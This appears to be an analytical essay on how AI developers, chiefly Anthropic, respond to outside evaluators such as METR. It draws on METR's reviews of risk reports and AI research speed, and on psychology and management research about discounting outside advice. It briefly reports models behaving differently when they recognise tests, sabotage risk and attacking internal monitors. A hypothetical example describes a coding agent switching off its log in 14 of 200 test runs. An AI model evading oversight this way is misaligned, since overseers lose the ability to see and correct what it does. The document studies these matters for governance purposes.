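The clearest example is METR's review of the automated research section. METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" that the risk was very low if it had to rely on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own later tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. In March, METR had also said that it would be less confident in its conclusion about sabotage if the model had not been public for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who received the same documents before the launch would not have had the evidence from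 either period of public use.

None of the three reviews could have delayed a launch, because Anthropic had already released the models. The stakes in the automated research section were also low. Anthropic said that if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 lacked the relevant abilities, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive.

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) also made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests, but it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. An assessment at this stage could in principle affect a launch, though it depends heavily on the developer's own account of its model.

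### Later reports and METR's recommendations

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several subjects on which METR had asked for more work. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. It also includes evaluations of the automated system that monitors how models behave inside the company. METR had suggested testing the monitors in 2025, and in March 2026 it recommended attacking them to find their weaknesses.

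Anthropic also updated its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Earlier in the year, METR had objected that ruling out full automation was not enough, since AI might speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction. The current threshold concerns the speed of research, which addresses this objection fairly directly.

There is some sign that METR's recommendations had an effect beyond the documents it reviewed. But Anthropic's own safety staff could easily have wanted the same changes, and the company had other reasons to revisit its threshold as its models improved. Listing evaluation awareness as a limitation also only partly answers METR's main objection, because METR had wanted Anthropic to measure how often models recognize a test and how much this changes their behavior.

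### Had AI doubled Anthropic's speed?

The sharpest disagreement so far was over Anthropic's claim in the August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this judgment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

The factor of two matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more capable. As Ajeya Cotra describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold requires overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

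Outsiders who read the public report could not tell how close Anthropic's estimate was to a factor of two. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the report without an invitation in *Anthropic Risk Report* and was moderately reassured, assuming that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. METR could partly check that assumption because it had the private version. According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

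In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's suggestion seems right. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "not yet" gave readers a firmer impression than the evidence allowed.

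METR published a longer study of Anthropic's speed on the same day. Its staff had spent more than eleven weeks with the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa report estimates from the study that vary a good deal.

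| What METR looked at | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| All the evidence together | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark score, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Employees' informal guesses about their own work | About 12 times |

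The last row measures something different. An employee who sets up experiments twelve times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many of the experiments may produce nothing useful. Anthropic had made a similar point about its own figures. Its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called that increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

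METR and Anthropic may also have disagreed less than it appears, because a doubling of speed can be measured against past speed or against speed without AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now 2 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 1.0 increase, and progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then have made Anthropic only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). Benzinga's account of the August claim uses the second comparison, with a company that lacks AI. By that measure, Anthropic could have been right that AI had not doubled its speed even if METR was right that its speed had doubled.

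The calculation is rough because the 80% is a guess. If progress were 3 times as fast, the same method would give a factor of about 2.1. The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's models improved relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was, and the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate, not an average. The models are also those of July, while METR's estimate is for October.

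Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material. Speaking for herself, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic did not say that it had, but in the same week it told prospective investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, a more urgent statement than the one in August. The change does not show that METR had persuaded the company, because three more months had passed and companies have a strong legal incentive to warn investors about anything that might go wrong.

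Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much." He did not dismiss the study for coming from outsiders, but because he already held many of its conclusions, his reply doesn't show how he would have responded to one he disliked.

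### Vetoes and redactions

Anthropic could also influence what the public learned about these disagreements. Its rights varied from one review to the next.

| METR review | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First sabotage report, October 2025 | Review the text before publication | No changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Veto or redact | METR rephrased one minor issue |
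| Automated research, May 2026 | Veto or redact | No redactions |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment section of the August report, October 2026 | Veto or redact | No redactions; minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| Study of research speed, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

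A blocked review would not be published, so the absence of vetoes from the table is by itself weak evidence that none occurred. But during the March and May reviews, METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had blocked a review. METR also reports that Anthropic's checks did not change METR's conclusions in the October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

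The heaviest redactions came in the autumn review, for which METR had some of its deepest access. In the earlier reviews, METR had mostly judged arguments that Anthropic meant to publish, and the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions. In the autumn, it saw scores for unreleased models and details of how Anthropic trains them, which would be valuable to competitors. Anthropic told METR that it had removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

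The reason is plausible, and it is partly a safety reason if one thinks AI is already advancing too fast. But the redactions mean that outsiders cannot judge who was right about the threshold. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what it concealed, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

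## How much weight people give to judgments other than their own

Anthropic and METR mostly stated their conclusions in words such as "low" and "very low," so nobody can calculate how far METR's opinion moved Anthropic's. Psychologists who study advice ask people for numbers instead. Across more than a hundred samples, people on average moved less than halfway toward an advisor's estimate, even though the advisor was often about as accurate as they were. Psychologists use the term *egocentric discounting* for giving one's own opinion more weight than someone else's equally good one.

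### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of this research uses the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then makes a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. After answering every question, the students went through the list again on a computer. For each event, they saw their first estimate next to one from an anonymous advisor, drawn at random from 50 estimates that earlier students had made, and then gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, and they weren't told the right answers during the task.

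The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In Yaniv's sample question, a student first guesses that the canal opened in 1905, and the advisor says 1830. A student who stays at 1905 gives the advice a weight of 0, one who switches to 1830 gives it a weight of 1, and one who settles on 1890 gives it a weight of 0.2. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have produced the right answer.

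The formula divides by zero when the advice matches the first estimate, so researchers couldn't apply it to a case like the early version of Claude Opus 4, where Anthropic and Apollo had found much the same problem.

### Why the scale matters for small risks

Suppose a manager puts the chance of a serious incident at 2%, an outside evaluator says 10%, and the manager settles on 4%. The manager has moved 2 of the 8 percentage points between the two estimates, which gives the evaluator's judgment a weight of 0.25.

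The same change looks bigger in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which treats equal multiplications of the odds as equal steps. The manager went from 1:49 to 1:24, which roughly doubles the odds, while adopting the outsider's 1:9 would have multiplied them by 5.4. In log-odds, the manager moved from −3.89 to −3.18, and the outsider's estimate was −2.20. The manager therefore moved 0.71 of the 1.69 needed to reach the outsider's estimate, a weight of about 0.42.

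The gap between weights calculated in percentages and in log-odds widens as risks get smaller. If a manager starts at 1 in 10,000, hears someone else's estimate of 1 in 100 and settles on 1 in 1,000, the weight given to that estimate is 0.09 in percentages and 0.50 in log-odds. A researcher who used percentages would conclude that the manager had almost ignored the warning, even though it raised the manager's estimate tenfold.

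Percentages are better for measuring how much the advice changed the expected harm, because expected harm is proportional to probability. Log-odds are better for measuring how much the manager trusted the outsider's evidence, because a given piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting odds.

A poorly chosen scale can produce a false sign of motivated discounting. If one manager estimates a risk at 2% and hears 10%, while another estimates it at 10% and hears 2%, both move halfway in log-odds by revising their estimates to about 4.5%. Measured in percentages, however, the first has given the advice a weight of 0.32 and the second a weight of 0.68, so the first seems to resist bad news and the second to welcome good news.

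### What the experiments found

Yaniv's students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, although they and their advisors came from the same population and made errors of similar size. Of the 30 students, 28 gave it an average weight below 0.5. Yaniv knew the right answers, so he could calculate the best weight for each question. Those weights averaged 0.44.

The shortfall made the students' estimates only slightly less accurate. Even their limited use of advice cut the average error from 56 years to 45. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut it by only another 3% to 6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all.

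Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training in a judgment task, then replaced feedback on their answers with advice. According to Yaniv, people moved about 20% to 30% of the way toward the advice. They took more from advisors with more experience than themselves, but even experienced people took some from novices. Harvey and Fischer suspected that people don't like to reject help completely. If so, a small concession to an outside reviewer may be partly a courtesy, which makes it weak evidence of trust.

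Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used three studies to measure how much weight people gave advice and a fourth to measure what they would pay for it. People could tell good advice from poor but gave both too little weight. They also formed opinions of their advisors quickly, and the results suggested that an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. An outside evaluator who raises one false alarm might therefore need several correct ones to regain their reputation.

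The best overall estimate comes from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which combined 346 results from 129 samples with 17,296 participants.

| Kind of advice | Average weight |
|---|---|
| All advice | 0.39 |
| From an advisor described in a way that suggests low quality | 0.32 |
| From an advisor described neutrally | 0.37 |
| From an advisor described in a way that suggests high quality | 0.48 |
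| Neutral advisor, question with a definite answer | 0.35 |
| Neutral advisor, subjective or uncertain question | 0.55 |

The overall figure may be a little high, because Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies that found low weights were missing from the literature. The description of the advisor was the only factor that clearly predicted the overall weight once they controlled for the other factors. Even advisors described as good got slightly less than half the weight, although they deserved more than half if they really were better than the judges.

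The last row is more encouraging for outside evaluators, since estimates of AI risk are uncertain. But the uncertain questions included coffee sales and ratings of physicians, on which most participants probably had no strong opinion, whereas a developer's safety staff may have spent months on the question before an outsider's report arrives. In Yaniv's experiment, the better-informed half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest.

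Informed people may also resist surprising advice the most. In a second experiment with 48 people, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from each person's first estimate. Among the better-informed half, the weight given to advice fell from 0.33 when it was near their estimate to 0.17 when it was distant. The other half gave advice a weight of around 0.5, with no clear pattern by distance. The experts' response is somewhat reasonable, because an expert who hears a very different number has reason to think the other person made a mistake. But it also means that an outside warning could influence a developer's experts least when it differs most from what they believe, which is when they would learn the most from it if it were right.

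The effect of distance is less well established than the basic discounting effect. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites one later study that found the opposite effect and another that found none.

### Ignoring advice and averaging it

When people receive advice, they often keep their own answer, split the difference or adopt the advisor's answer outright. As Love and colleagues explain, Soll and Larrick (2009) plotted the weights from individual estimates, such as guesses of the average salary of a business school's graduates, and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, which correspond to these three responses. An average weight of 0.3 therefore need not mean that people typically move 30% of the way toward advice. Somebody who ignores seven pieces of advice and fully adopts three has the same average.

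*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analyzes more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies with a model that separates ignoring advice, compromising with it, and adopting it fully. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. The studies varied a great deal, though, and in some, people ignored advice more often than they compromised.

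A developer that moves 30% of the way toward each of ten outside findings may make ten small edits and fix nothing, whereas one that fully accepts three findings and rejects the other seven will fix three faults. How it chooses those three is then important.

### How much weight advice deserves

Whether 0.39 is too low depends on how accurate the advisor is. Suppose that neither person tends to err in a particular direction and that their errors are independent, meaning that the size of one person's error gives no clue to the other's. The variance of each person's errors, which is their average squared size, measures how inaccurate that person is. If the judge gives the advice a weight of *w*, the variance of the final estimate is

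(1 − *w*)² × own variance + *w*² × advisor's variance

This is smallest when

*w* = own variance / (own variance + advisor's variance)

If a judge and an advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight for the advisor's estimate is 0.5, and averaging the two estimates cuts the typical error by 29%. If the advisor's typical error is twice the judge's, the variance is four times as large, so the best weight is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. Giving that advisor a weight of 0.5 would make the judge's typical error about 12% larger than it would be with no advice.

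A weight of 0.2 can therefore be right. Yaniv could call his students' weight of 0.27 too low only because he knew their advisors were about as accurate as the students. Outside evaluators often have less access than a developer's own staff, which may make their errors larger, but nobody has measured how much larger.

The formula also explains why Yaniv's students lost so little. When two people are equally accurate, giving the other person's estimate a weight of 0.27 still cuts the typical error by 22%.

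Errors are often correlated, which means that two people tend to be wrong together, perhaps because they relied on the same data. The best weight is then

*w* = (own variance − *c*) / (own variance + advisor's variance − 2*c*)

where *c* is the covariance, a measure of how strongly the errors move together. For two equally accurate people the best weight is still 0.5, but averaging helps less. With a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the typical error by 13% instead of 29%. For the advisor whose errors are twice as large, the best weight falls from 0.2 to zero at the same correlation, because that advisor mostly repeats the judge's mistakes and adds new ones.

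An outside reviewer who works only from a developer's own test results will probably share many of the developer's errors, so even a very competent review adds less than new tests would. People seem to be bad at noticing this difference. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky argue in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (2009) that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict, yet gain some confidence when opinions that were never independent agree. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (2021) reports that when people get no feedback on who was right, correlated errors also distort which advisors they trust. Estimates of catastrophic risk rarely get such feedback in time to be useful.

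### Why people fall short of the ideal weight

People can give advice too little weight even when they are told how good the advisor is. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 89 participants. Each participant judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, stated their confidence, saw an artificial advisor's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. Every participant worked with seven advisors that differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence tracked it. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants how well each advisor and they themselves had performed. Participants adjusted to the different advisors but still gave their own judgments too much weight, and they did especially badly with the better advisors.

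Ignorance is therefore not the whole explanation. Rivalry with other people isn't either, because the advisors were programs.

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes another possibility, anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first number they thought of. A third possibility is that people think too highly of themselves.

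*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* describes an experiment in which some participants revised their own estimate after seeing another person's, while others combined two other people's estimates. All participants got the same feedback on the accuracy of past estimates. Those revising their own estimate often ignored the other person's, while those combining two other people's estimates often averaged them. Neither unequal access to the reasons behind the estimates nor inflated self-regard adequately explained the difference.

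This is the laboratory result closest to source discounting as defined for the release committee's memo, because people treated estimates of equal quality differently based on who had produced them.

### Pairs that reject outside estimates

Developers usually make release decisions in groups. In *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller found that pairs took less outside advice than individuals did. Participants estimated percentages, such as the share of households that own pets, either alone or with a partner. Individuals then gave an outside estimate a weight of about 0.32, while pairs gave it about 0.20. The pairs were more confident, which seemed to explain part of the difference. The pairs' final answers would have been significantly more accurate if they had taken as much advice as individuals did.

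Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt objected in 2013 that pairs should take less advice than individuals. A pair's estimate already combines two opinions, so the pair should give a third opinion a weight of one third, while an individual should give a second opinion a weight of one half. The ideal weight for a pair is therefore two thirds of the ideal for an individual, and Minson and Mueller's pairs gave advice about two thirds of the weight that individuals gave it. On this view, pairs and individuals underweighted advice by about the same proportion.

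Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that the pairs had not contributed two independent opinions, because the partners had started talking before either had settled on an estimate. The pairs' average error was 40.4 percentage points, compared with 34.4 for the average of two people's separate estimates. Minson and Mueller calculated that the pairs should have given an individual's advice a weight of 52.9%, well above one third.

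The critics, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, then ran three new experiments with 303 pairs and 194 individuals, reported in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do* (2019). Pairs took less advice in all three, giving it an average weight of around 0.2, against 0.3 or slightly more for individuals. In two of the experiments, some pairs wrote down separate estimates before talking and others started talking immediately. On Minson and Mueller's original questions, the average errors across all three experiments were 14.2 percentage points for pairs that wrote first, 15.3 for pairs that talked immediately and 16.2 for individuals. The pairs that talked immediately therefore had reason to take somewhat more advice than those that wrote first, but both took about the same amount.

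The pairs behaved as if two people's judgment were always better than one person's, and didn't notice when the two had mostly influenced each other. Both sides of the dispute were partly right. Pairs should often take less advice than individuals, but these pairs did so whether or not it was justified. Greater confidence explained only about a tenth of the difference between pairs and individuals in the new experiments, so the original explanation of why pairs resist advice looks incomplete.

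Schultze and colleagues proposed a formula for larger groups. If a person working alone gives one advisor a weight of *A*, a group of *N* people should be expected to give that advisor

1 / (*N* + 1) × (*A* / 0.5)

This predicts that a release committee of seven, whose members would each give the advice a weight of 0.3 if working alone, would give it a weight of 0.075. If the committee starts at 2% and the outsider says 10%, the committee would move to 2.6%. Seven independent and equally accurate members should give the outsider a weight of 0.125, so the committee would underweight the advice only somewhat. But if all seven got their 2% from the same internal memo, they would have roughly one opinion among them, so the ideal weight would be close to 0.5 and they should move to about 6%.

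This is a rough guess, because the evidence supports the formula only for pairs. A larger group can contain a majority and a dissenter, and one member who agrees with the outsider could change the discussion completely.

The evidence is also mixed on how people treat advice from a group. In both Minson and Mueller's study and the first replication, people gave a pair's advice no more weight than an individual's. But *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that people rated larger groups as more accurate, especially when the group's size was obvious. Evaluators usually work in teams, and a report signed with an organization's name may not show how many people independently reached its conclusion.

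### Power and responsibility

The people who approve a release are also usually powerful. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), Kelly See and colleagues argue that power makes people discount advice more, largely by raising their confidence in their own judgment. Part of their evidence came from people's reports about their coworkers in real workplaces, which makes the study more relevant to companies than most of this research.

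People may give more weight to others' judgments when a decision is important. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer report that experienced people took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments as on others. They thought these people were sharing responsibility for a possible mistake.

It is hard to say which tendency would be stronger in a release committee, where powerful people make important decisions. The wish to share responsibility may not help an evaluator who brings bad news either way, because an executive who wants to share the blame if something goes wrong gains most from an outsider who approves of the release.

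### From estimates to release decisions

Students guessing dates for small bonuses seem very different from executives deciding whether to release a model, though the use of students is probably the least important difference. Bailey and colleagues found no sign that students and other people take different amounts of advice, and one of their samples consisted of 199 professionals, who gave advice a weight of 0.40. But those professionals were estimating the cost of vacations and furniture, so this is not evidence about experts working in their own field.

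A more serious difference is that the advisor in these experiments normally gives only a number, whereas METR gives reasons in its reviews and Anthropic can ask it to explain them. If people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the advisor's, as Yaniv proposes, they should discount a well-argued report less than a number. Schultze and colleagues also thought that groups might judge advice better if they could question the advisor. This is less certain because unequal access to reasons did not adequately explain the results of the experiment that separated people's own estimates from those of others.

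The laboratory setting also removes most motives for discounting other people's judgments. Yaniv's students worked in private, earned money for accuracy and never had to justify an earlier answer. A release committee that has already defended its risk estimate to the board could easily give an unwelcome finding less weight than the students gave to strangers' estimates.

Some researchers doubt that discounting is a mistake outside the laboratory. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out that most of these experiments do not involve real advice, offered to help somebody decide. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people bring habits from a world in which trusting others too readily can be very harmful. This argument reasonably defends caution toward a rival or a campaigner, but it is less convincing when the developer chose the evaluator,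 gave it access and in some cases paid it.

Evidence from real decisions is harder to interpret. Yaniv cites a review of genetic counseling, which found that people's intentions before counseling were the best predictor of their reproductive decisions afterward. But the decision to have a child depends on far more than the probability of a disease, so these people may have accepted the counselor's estimates and still kept to their plans. Similarly, an organization that keeps its release date after receiving an outside AI risk assessment may have accepted the assessment but kept the date for other reasons.

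Because a release decision is usually yes or no, a small difference in the weight given to an outside estimate can change the decision or have no effect on it. Suppose a committee would delay a release if it put the risk at 5% or more. Its own estimate is 2%, and an outsider's is 10%. With the weight of 0.27 from Yaniv's first experiment, the committee ends at 4.2% and releases the model. With the 0.39 from the meta-analysis, it ends at 5.1% and delays. If its threshold were 20%, it would release the model even if it fully adopted the outsider's estimate.

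The most important limitation is that these experiments compare a person's own opinion with somebody else's, not an insider's with an outsider's. To an executive, a memo from the company's safety team is also somebody else's opinion. Egocentric discounting alone could lead the executive to give too little weight to internal and external memos alike, which would fit the OpenAI cases in which managers overrode warnings from their own staff. It would produce a bias against outsiders only if the executive had come to see the safety team's estimate as their own, for instance after helping to write it or defending it in public. Otherwise the bias would need another cause, such as a not-invented-here attitude toward anything from outside the group.

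## Why groups reject or welcome knowledge from outside

Engineers complained about a not-invented-here attitude long before anybody measured it. They described project groups that had worked together so long that they thought nobody else could know anything useful about their specialty. A release committee with that attitude would show source discounting by trusting a memo less just because an outsider wrote it. Studies of companies give the complaint some support, but they also describe managers who ignore an idea from their own colleagues and then admire the same idea when it comes from a competitor.

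### Katz and Allen's project groups

In the classic test, *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, Katz and Allen (1980) followed 345 professionals in 50 project groups at one American company's research laboratory. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the professionals listed everyone they had talked to about work. Nine senior managers then rated the projects they knew on a scale from 1 to 7.

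| Average time members had spent on the project | Average performance rating (10 groups each) |
|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

Groups seem to have improved as their members learned to work together, but the longest-lived groups did worst. Differences between the five tenure bands account for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings, leaving most of it unexplained.

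Among the 30 groups that had averaged at least 2.5 years together, longer tenure also went with less contact with professionals outside the company (a correlation of −0.32). This fits the engineers' story. However, members of these groups also talked less to each other, the opposite of what Katz and Allen had expected, and contact with suppliers and customers didn't fall. The older groups may simply have settled into a routine that needed less conversation of any kind.

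In the published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), Katz and Allen blamed the decline in performance mostly on reduced communication, both within the group and with important outside sources. Their analysis only weakly supports the role of outside sources. In development projects, contact with outside professionals explained none of the older groups' worse performance, while contact with the company's other divisions, such as marketing, explained about half. In technical service projects, contact within the group explained the most. Only six research projects had enough tenure to examine, too few for this analysis.

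The study also measured conversations, not attitudes. A group might stop talking to outsiders because it despises them, because it already knows what they would say, or because its project has reached a stage that needs little help. None of the ten oldest groups performed especially well, so Katz and Allen couldn't tell whether an old group that kept up its outside contacts would have avoided the decline. They also compared different groups rather than following the same ones for years, so they couldn't rule out that the best groups broke up early because their members were promoted.

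### What "outside" means, and what the attitude is for

Later researchers defined not-invented-here as an attitude. David Antons and Frank Piller (2015) give the most developed account, which Hannen, Antons and colleagues summarize in *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (2019). Knowledge can be external because it comes from another discipline, organization or place.

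An AI evaluator can be an outsider in any of these ways. A virologist who tells machine-learning engineers that their model gives dangerous laboratory advice is an outsider by discipline, even if the developer employs her. METR's researchers are outsiders by organization but have skills close to those of the people whose work they review. Britain's AI Security Institute is an outsider to OpenAI by organization and place, and partly by discipline when it tests for biological misuse. An internal safety team can also face this attitude if the engineers who build the product see it as a separate group.

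Antons and Piller identify five functions the attitude can serve for the person who holds it. The hypothetical examples below show how each might affect the response to the outside memo about the coding agent, which switched off its log in 14 of 200 test runs.

| Function | What the person gains by rejecting the knowledge | Possible response to the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Ego-defensive | Protects pride in their own expertise | The engineer who designed the log calls the test naive |
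| Value-expressive | Affirms their values | A manager who believes AI will save lives dismisses the evaluators as enemies of progress |
| Social-adjustive | Protects the standing of their group | The engineer's teammates close ranks |
| Knowledge | Keeps their beliefs consistent | A researcher who is sure the agent is honest dwells on the 186 clean runs |
| Utilitarian | Gains rewards or avoids costs | Nobody checks the result, because bonuses go to people who make their own discoveries |

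Only the social-adjustive function clearly depends on the warning coming from an outsider. The engineer's pride could suffer just as much if a colleague found the flaw, and the researcher's belief in the agent would be just as hard to give up. So some of what people call not-invented-here would remain even if internal staff signed the memo, and that part isn't source discounting. The utilitarian function depends on how the company pays people. Chen (2020), in *Why do we not listen to outside wisdom and evidence?*, suggests rewarding employees for adopting valuable outside knowledge as well as for creating their own.

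### Evidence from companies

Hannen and colleagues report that a German engineering association with more than 3,100 member companies published six technical problems its members had failed to solve. It received nearly 20 proposals for each, many of them feasible. The members adopted none, and their developers insisted on working out their own solutions. This seems unreasonable, although a feasible design can still be expensive to adapt or raise legal problems over who owns it.

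Managers may also favor ideas from their own part of a company. At a large consumer goods firm, middle managers judged about 10,000 employee ideas between 2006 and 2008, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Innovation and the enemy within*. Reitzig and Sorenson (2013), in *Biases in the selection stage of bottom‐up strategy formulation*, analyzed these judgments and found that managers were biased in favor of ideas from their own subunit. If the same is true at AI developers, a product manager could discount the safety team's assessments for much the same reason as an outside evaluator's.

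A later experiment found no such bias. Dahlander, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Blinded by the person?*, asked innovation managers at a multinational technology company to rate real ideas from employees, and randomly hid the proposer's name, unit and location about half the time. This is close to the ideal experiment with identical memos, except that every proposer worked for the same company. Across 1,837 ratings, ideas averaged 3.35 out of 7 with the information and 3.29 without it. If managers favored their own unit, hiding the information should have lowered their ratings of its ideas relative to other ideas, but the difference changed by only 0.03 points.

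That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.47, because only about 13% of the ideas came from the rater's own unit. The study could have missed a modest bias. An online follow-up with 1,543 people also found no bias, but it tested only the effect of the proposer's gender.

Dahlander and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the managers in their study rated early ideas without having to choose between them, while Reitzig and Sorenson studied selection. People may rate outsiders' ideas fairly but favor their own group when they have to divide a budget. At an AI developer, bias against outsiders would then be more likely to appear when engineers decide which faults to repair first than when they grade the severity of each one, so a study that looked only at severity grades could miss it.

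Resistance to outside knowledge also seems to depend on who it comes from. *In Search for the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome* (Hussinger and Wastyn, 2011) used a survey of 905 German manufacturers, 90 of which reported that internal resistance had delayed, stopped or prevented an innovation project between 2000 and 2002. Firms that had used outside knowledge were not significantly more likely to report resistance. Resistance was 35% more likely at firms that had used knowledge from competitors, but there was no such increase for knowledge from suppliers, customers or universities. The increase for competitors' knowledge appeared only among the most profitable third of firms.

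Hussinger and Wastyn attribute this to the threat to a group's identity. A competitor does the same work, so accepting its knowledge means admitting that it did the work better, and employees of a successful firm have more pride to lose. The survey results fit this explanation but can't establish it, because the survey did not record whether the projects employees resisted were the ones that used a competitor's knowledge. Only one firm in ten reported any resistance, so a 35% increase probably amounts to a few percentage points.

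If the explanation is right, an AI developer's safety staff are likely to resist evaluators with skills like their own more than specialists in unfamiliar fields. That would be unfortunate, since evaluators with similar skills are often the best able to check the staff's work. The most successful developers would also be the least receptive to outside assessments.

### Measuring the attitude and reducing it

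Hannen and colleagues surveyed research and development professionals about 565 projects that involved an outside partner. People with a more negative attitude toward outside knowledge tended to make less use of the partner's knowledge (a correlation of −0.37) and to report less successful projects (−0.28).

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the survey can't separate source discounting from justified discounting. Hannen and colleagues measured the attitude by asking people to rate their partner's information on six scales, including irrelevant to relevant and low quality to high quality. Someone whose partner really had supplied poor information would therefore score high on not-invented-here, use little of the information and quite possibly have a bad project. In earlier tests the scale agreed moderately with other measures of attitude, but those tests concerned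 whole fields of knowledge, such as management, rather than a particular partner's work.

Other surveys ask one person about the attitudes of an entire firm, as Burcharth and Fosfuri (2015) did at 169 small and medium-sized Danish companies. Hannen and colleagues report that the attitude was stronger at companies with more formal programs for teaching new employees the company's ways, though less so where the company's knowledge was highly specialized. These programs seem to build loyalty, which may come with a low opinion of outsiders. A developer could keep such programs but have new engineers meet its outside evaluators in their first weeks.

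In 32 interviews with research staff, Hannen and colleagues found 13 methods that companies use to counter negative attitudes toward outside knowledge. All 32 people mentioned meetings and other contact with outsiders, and 24 mentioned persuading colleagues with arguments and success stories. Only five mentioned hiding an idea's origin until a later stage. Most of these methods have never been properly tested.

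The few tests provide limited evidence. In a study of 331 Danish manufacturers, firms that gave employees more professional training were slightly less resistant to outside knowledge, but the correlation was only −0.13, so training accounted for less than 2% of the variation. At a chemical company, employees in the more open business units scored 2.4 out of 7 for this resistance, compared with 3.7 in a more closed unit. That difference is large, but open-minded people may have chosen to work in the open units.

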